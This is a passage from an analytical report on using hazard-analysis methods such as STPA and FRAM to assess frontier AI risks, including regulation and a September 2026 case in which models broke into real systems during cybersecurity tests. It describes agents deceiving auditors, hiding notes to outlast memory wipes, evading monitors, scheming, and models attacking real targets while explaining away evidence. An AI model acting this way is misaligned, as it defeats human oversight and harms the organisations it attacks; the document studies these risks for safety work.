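MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reported a more careful test. Two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then agreed on a joint answer for each. Their initial agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The team compared eight language models' classifications with the joint answers. After the team revised its instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the joint answers on all five classifications at least as closely as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

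This is encouraging, but 0.31 is a low score to beat. The models' target was probably also easier to match, because two people's joint answer tends to contain fewer errors than either person's first attempt. And the team improved its instructions using the same ten incidents it used to measure the result. MIT plans a larger study that will set some incidents aside for checking.

Even perfect ratings wouldn't make the database representative. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) used a version with 1,498 incidents and counted 567 of them under malicious actors. That 38% can't be taken as malicious actors' share of all AI harm, because reporting is voluntary, which MIT acknowledges biases the sample. Public reports also rarely reveal who had the authority to stop a system or what they knew at the time. A CAST investigation needs those details, and usually only the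 company has them.

### What the rules require

Four sets of rules now address some of these topics. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The other three are US state laws, including California's, which has been in force since January 2026, and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027.

| | Identifying risks | Publication | Reporting serious incidents | Annual independent audit |
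|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Follow a structured process and develop scenarios for each risk | Summaries of the framework and model reports, as necessary | Without undue delay | No |
| California SB 53 | Explain how the company identifies and assesses catastrophic risks | Safety framework | Within 15 days | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Within 72 hours | No |
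| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as New York | As in New York, plus a redacted audit report | Within 72 hours | Yes, from 2028 |

None of them requires STPA or any other named hazard-analysis method. The EU comes closest to what Mylius wants. The commitments in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* include the structured process and the scenarios, and before releasing a model, a developer must send the EU's AI Office a report on it. According to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories will often have to use at least the "state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If experts came to regard STPA as the state of the art, a developer would find it harder to justify relying on a workshop. The evidence comparing STPA with other methods is currently too weak to settle whether it is the state of the art.

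The American laws start from dangers that legislators have already chosen. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. A developer must describe how it decides whether a model is capable of such things, but needn't explain how it looked for ways they could happen.

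Both laws also require developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. A hazard analysis would be most useful as evidence for this requirement. Mylius's scenario is very close to the oversight risk, and his loss scenarios could support the regular summaries of internal risk that developers must send to the state.

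Outsiders would learn less from the incident rules. New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger. A leak of confidential code wouldn't normally qualify unless it led to catastrophic harm, or the agent had deceived the company to defeat its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Even the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if someone is injured or killed. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous, aggregated information, starting in 2028. Developers mostly don't have to report near misses, which harm nobody but can reveal the same flaws.

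New York's law could give Mylius's request to publish a method more force than he asked for. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If its framework said it uses STPA, it would have to use it. That would make the statement more valuable to outsiders, but it would also give a cautious lawyer a reason to prefer "structured processes", a commitment that is much harder to violate.

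Illinois adds an annual audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies as the Act's most significant departure from the California and New York laws. In the text that the Illinois Senate passed, the auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. If the framework named STPA, the auditor could ask for the control structure, the unsafe control actions and the evidence for each protection. If it mentioned only expert workshops, the auditor could confirm little more than that the workshops took place. The audit checks compliance, however, so a developer could pass with a poor list of hazards.

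### Should there be a standard?

Carmakers use a more detailed method to decide how much safety work is enough. Under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in cars, engineers rate each hazardous event by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could keep control. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous work. Brake failure at high speed therefore gets much more attention than a broken tail light.

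The American laws contain only a weak version of this idea. Both the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) and New York's Act state an intention that developers take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But New York's main duties depend on the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue, and they don't become stricter as a model becomes more dangerous. As Barrett and colleagues point out, no equivalent of ISO 26262 exists for frontier AI, so developers must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

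Copying the car standard for AI would be difficult. Engineers know roughly how often people drive in the rain, but nobody has good figures for how often an AI agent will have a chance to leak code while its supervisors are under pressure. Feakins and colleagues think equivalent standards for AI could still be valuable, although they note long-standing reservations about integrity levels. They also oppose turning safety-case arguments into fixed rules, because safety cases are supposed to be tailored to the system and its context.

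Mylius considers it too early for a rigid standard because analysts first need to try STPA on several threats and learn which details need fixing. Until then, he suggests that developers share their analyses and agree on terms, system boundaries and common control actions, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. He models this on AUTOSAR, a set of shared software interfaces that lets carmakers reuse one another's work. A regulator could follow the same advice by letting each developer choose its method but requiring it to name that method and show the results to an auditor.

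## Whether the methods transfer to frontier AI

Making developers name their method would do little good if methods designed for brakes and aircraft don't work on AI. Mylius answers five objections, mostly about time, money and staff. Objections based on the nature of AI systems are harder to dismiss.

### Time, money and staff

STPA could take too long for a company that releases a new model every few months. Mylius's demonstration has at least 24 control actions, and an analyst has to answer four questions about each, or about a hundred in total, before writing any loss scenarios. Concentrating on one loss, as Mylius suggests, saves work on the scenarios, but the analyst still has to go through every control action. Answering a hundred short questions is tedious, but it doesn't seem excessive for analyzing an agent that can read a company's most valuable code.

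Mylius's main evidence on how much effort the analysis takes is Google's pilot, which concerned the reliability of online services. He offers no comparable figure for an AI deployment. He expects later analyses to take less effort because a company could reuse parts of the first one, but that depends on how much its systems change in between. A trial still looks feasible. In spring 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and a company that can do that can spare two people for STPA. Google's figures don't establish whether a company should analyse all its products this way.

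Mylius points out that companies can gain expertise through training courses or by hiring experts, but two people who have just finished a course may produce a less thorough analysis than a team with an experienced facilitator. Getting AI companies to listen may be harder than hiring experts. One systems safety engineer who also worries about extreme risks from AI reports serious scepticism from AI organisations about whether the discipline applies to them. The engineer blames both sides, saying that many safety professionals underestimate how new the problems of AI are, and that many AI researchers notice this and then reject everything else the profession knows.

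The remaining practical objection is that existing processes are good enough, and two outside reviews give mixed evidence on this. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. So a developer can persuade a well-informed outsider without naming a hazard analysis method. But METR had a private version of the second report and a lot of unpublished data, and both reviews concerned a risk already on Anthropic's list, so they don't tell us much about risks that nobody listed.

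### Judgement without failure rates

STPA depends on the analyst's judgement, and critics may prefer a method that produces numbers. Mylius replies that there is little data to calculate from when a risk is severe and has no precedent. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) studied how an AI company might lose control of its own coding agents. They had no past catastrophes to calculate from, because no catastrophic loss of control has happened so far.

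A clean record gives less reassurance than it seems to. Suppose 1,000 similar deployments pass without a catastrophe. The highest risk per deployment that is still compatible with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

A 0.3% chance of catastrophe each time would be far too high. The next model will also differ from the ones that produced the record, so the real risk could be even higher.

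This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to put probabilities in a fault tree or reach 99.3% confidence in each claim of a safety case. It matters less for finding hazards with STPA, which needs no failure rates. But a company with 40 loss scenarios still has to decide which to fix first. Carlucci and colleagues refused to rank theirs because estimates based on public information would look more reliable than they were.

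Risks are easier to quantify for cyberattacks, where analysts have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of threat data. One compromise for other risks is a method by Wisakanto and colleagues, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Assessors trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, put each risk in a broad band and write down their assumptions. A band avoids the false precision of a figure with two decimal places, but choosing one still requires judgment.

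Different analysts will also produce different lists. Carlucci and colleagues accept this about their own work and call it a standard property of such methods, which make judgements easier to audit but still depend on them. The same is true of methods other than STPA. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, expects five experienced engineers to draw five different fault trees of the same system.

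A company could use the disagreement to estimate how many unsafe control actions its teams have missed. Suppose one team finds 40 and a second finds 30, with 20 on both lists. If the teams search independently and every item is equally easy to find, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the obvious items and miss the same obscure ones. A small overlap would still be a clear warning that the lists are incomplete, and a company needs at least two teams to get it.

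### Models with no fixed operating conditions

Jackson and colleagues argue that risk assessment works in the nuclear and aerospace industries because engineers can specify and bound the ways a system might fail, and that they can't do this for general-purpose models in open-ended settings. Engineers design an aircraft for stated speeds, loads and weather, but nobody can list everything people will ask a chatbot to do.

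The best reply is that an analyst using STPA studies a particular deployment, not a model in the abstract. Mylius's agent has a finite set of permissions, a monitor and a blue team that can shut it off, even if its possible outputs are unlimited. The reply gets weaker as the developer's control decreases. Many of the people who give commands to a public chatbot are strangers to the developer. When a company lets anyone download a model, it gives up most of its control actions, so little of the control structure is left to analyze.

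Mylius chose to study agents working inside an AI company, as did Carlucci and colleagues. That case is important, but it is also one of the easiest for STPA, so their results shouldn't make us confident that the method would work for public releases.

### Models that work against their overseers

Unlike a faulty brake, an AI agent might mislead its supervisors, tamper with the logs they read or copy itself to somewhere they can't see. AI systems, or people using them, could also influence the legislators and regulators who are supposed to oversee AI. Some supporters of the systems approach raise this problem themselves. They still favour the approach because an analyst can examine each overseer in the control structure and ask how a model could corrupt their information, understanding, decisions or power to act.

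Mylius's demonstration includes some deception. In one scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve work that the auditor would otherwise find highly suspicious. He traces this to the fact that the agent can communicate with the auditor, and that auditors are not rotated and nobody else checks their decisions. In another scenario, the agent hides notes in ordinary files so that it can continue a plan after the system wipes its memory. STPA can therefore cover deception, as long as the analyst treats the agent as a possible opponent from the start.

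An incomplete analysis gives less protection when the model itself is trying to cause harm. If code could leak by accident in 100 equally likely ways and the company blocks 95 of them, it prevents 95% of accidental leaks. But an agent that is trying to leak the code, and is good at finding openings, might succeed through one of the other five nearly every time. Against such a model, the company also needs a red team to attack its safeguards and see whether they hold. The team can use STPA to find places to attack, but a completed set of STPA tables is much weaker evidence of safety for such a model than for a train door.

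### If nobody writes high-assurance safety cases

Greenblatt's prediction raises the question of what this analysis would be used for. In January 2025 he gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of making high-assurance safety cases if, within four years, they built AI that outperforms top human experts. By high assurance he meant roughly a total existential risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime.

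He had two main reasons. The company would have to protect its models from the most capable state hackers, which he thought no company would manage in time. It would also have to rule out scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Even with quite favourable evidence, he could imagine getting the probability of scheming down only to around 3%, and other safeguards would then have to cut the risk by another factor of about 12. He also didn't expect companies to pause for the many years this would take, because they would no longer be able to compete.

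A better list of hazards wouldn't solve any of these problems, but Mylius's point about ordinary risk assessments still holds and is compatible with Greenblatt's own view. Greenblatt thinks risk analysis is often a better frame than a safety case when development will go ahead anyway, and he values work that could produce clear evidence of danger or help people choose better protections. If an analyst discovers that security staff can't stop an urgent experiment, that is evidence of danger, and the company can fix the problem without solving scheming. The objection is a good reason not to promote STPA mainly as a route to high assurance, but it doesn't justify skipping the analysis.

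### A second analysis of an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues have produced the closest follow-up to Mylius's demonstration, and they thank him for comments. They described a generic AI company, drawing on developers' published policies and reports, current law, and research on AI control. They then applied three methods to the company's use of a coding agent.

The first was Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), in which analysts read a description of how a system should work and check whether each loop of commands and feedback is complete. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four control actions had no named person or team to carry them out:

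- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and writing quarterly summaries of them
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the agent's work
- reporting incidents

The public documents named someone who could temporarily widen a deployment before an audit, but no one who could narrow it. This fits Mylius's scenario of a late shutdown, in which security staff lack the authority to stop the agent. The documents don't make clear who has that authority.

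These are gaps in documents, however, and a company may have filled them privately. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and some of its riskier training in summer 2026, so someone there can evidently stop such work.

STPA needed little adaptation. One of the unsafe control actions was a command to kill the agent issued only after the agent has done harm, because the decision procedure is slow or the alert is waiting in a queue. Carlucci and colleagues reached a version of Mylius's finding from a broader set of sources, which is mildly encouraging, though they had read his paper.

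The third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to find how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to danger even when nothing has failed. In one pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside its code and confirms the explanation instead of checking the code. In another, the company installs a new model overnight while its monitors are still set up for the old one. In a slower pattern, staff grant more exceptions to the rules and remove alarms that never seem to catch anything, while the agent produces more and more code for the same number of reviewers. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the safeguards.

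FRAM transferred less easily. Its users normally treat technology as steady and people as variable, which is wrong for AI agents. They also assume that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so the method doesn't cover a model that deliberately evades its monitors. FRAM is also meant for observing real work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of it.

They acknowledge that they confirmed none of their findings with operational data. They set FMEA and fault trees aside on theoretical grounds without trying them, so the study adds no evidence about which method finds more. It does show that a small group of outsiders can use public material to develop specific, answerable questions. A company could answer most of these questions in an afternoon by naming the person responsible.

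To get answers to the rest, Carlucci and colleagues propose two tiers of disclosure. The public would see totals or redacted figures, such as how long staff take to respond to an alert or how many exceptions to the rules are in force. An auditor would see the full data in confidence, because publishing it could help an attacker. Anthropic already has a similar arrangement with METR, whose researchers can now use internal systems much as staff do, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. For the November review, Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the conclusions depended on the missing information. This arrangement seems sensible, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

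### Can language models share the work?

Mylius argues that STPA divides hazard analysis into small, clearly defined tasks, so language models could do some of them and leave less work for scarce experts. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool built on this principle. Ordinary code creates an empty slot for each of STPA's four questions about every command. The model must fill each slot by describing an unsafe control action or explaining why none applies, so it can't skip a question as a bored or careless person might.

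The results depended heavily on the model. Across an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, the five models' averages ranged from 45 to 183 unsafe control actions per system. Tetteh and colleagues measured coverage by searching the text for keywords, so the longer lists weren't necessarily better. The code also can't guarantee that the model has drawn the right control structure. If the model leaves out the contractor who restarts the agent, there will be no slot for the contractor's command.

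Comparisons with experts are less favorable. Fraunhofer IKS found that its assistant reduced experts' effort on a manufacturing example but identified hazards less completely than experts working without it. Siddique cites a test in which four leading models wrote scenarios for hazard and operability studies, a method from the process industries, and only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. He also cites Charalampidou and colleagues, who found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote.

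Those figures come from old models, and newer ones should do considerably better. When Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse itself, a stronger pair of models recovered all eight principles for governing such a tool, and a weaker pair recovered three. AI looks more certain to save effort on paperwork, though writing up an analysis is a different task from noticing what it lacks. In INL's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), experts who reviewed an AI-drafted chapter of a nuclear safety document judged it an acceptable first draft and expected such drafts to halve the effort.

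Siddique worries most that a model's draft, if it is good, narrows what people look for. An engineer who starts from the model's list may spend most of the day checking it and never think about the hazards outside it. He estimates that 60% to 70% of the effort would go on checking, but this is an assumption in a theoretical model, not a measurement. His remedy is easy enough to adopt even without a measurement. People do their own analysis first and then ask the model what they missed, or they and the model work separately and someone combines the lists.

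An extra difficulty arises when the system under analysis is itself a language model. A company that worries about its agent leaking code shouldn't rely on the same agent to list the ways code could leak. It could use a different model as a second analyst, but people should still draw the control structure and decide which hazards to leave out.

### The 2026 cybersecurity tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to break into a fictional target. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with the outside partner that built the tests.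 The earliest incident happened in January, and neither company noticed the problem until July.

It is easy to apply STPA's questions to these tests in hindsight, and the reading below is not Mylius's. Three commands stand out:

| Command | How it was unsafe | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Close off the network | Nobody made sure that it happened | The two companies misunderstood each other, and nobody checked every route to the internet |
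| Tell the model it has no internet access | Anthropic gave this information when it was false | The company's own picture of the test was wrong |
| Stop the test | Nobody stopped it when the model reached real systems | Nobody was monitoring these runs in real time |

An analyst who had included these commands would probably have asked about all three problems. The second is the most interesting, because telling a model it has no internet access sounds like a precaution but made the danger worse. A model that believes this has a reason to treat every real company it finds as part of the exercise. Anthropic now asks its partners to tell models not to use the internet, rather than that they have no access to it.

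The models' behaviour is a harder test for STPA. Anthropic found that they tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task. For the worst case, Anthropic reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. An analyst could have asked what would happen if the model attacked a target despite good evidence that it was real, but only experiments on the model could show how likely that was. Anthropic says its earlier tests had never combined mixed signals about whether the systems were real with a task that had no permitted solution.

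Anthropic later tested one possible safeguard, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning. The monitor would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to hide anything, so a model can apparently mislead its overseers without intending to. An analyst should therefore consider this possibility even for a model that everyone trusts.

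All of this assumes somebody would have included the tests in the diagram. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its security but admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Mylius's demonstration also leaves out testing before deployment, so a team that copied its scope would have missed the incidents. A one-line checklist item to confirm that the network is closed before each test would have caught the open connection without STPA, and Anthropic has since added that check.
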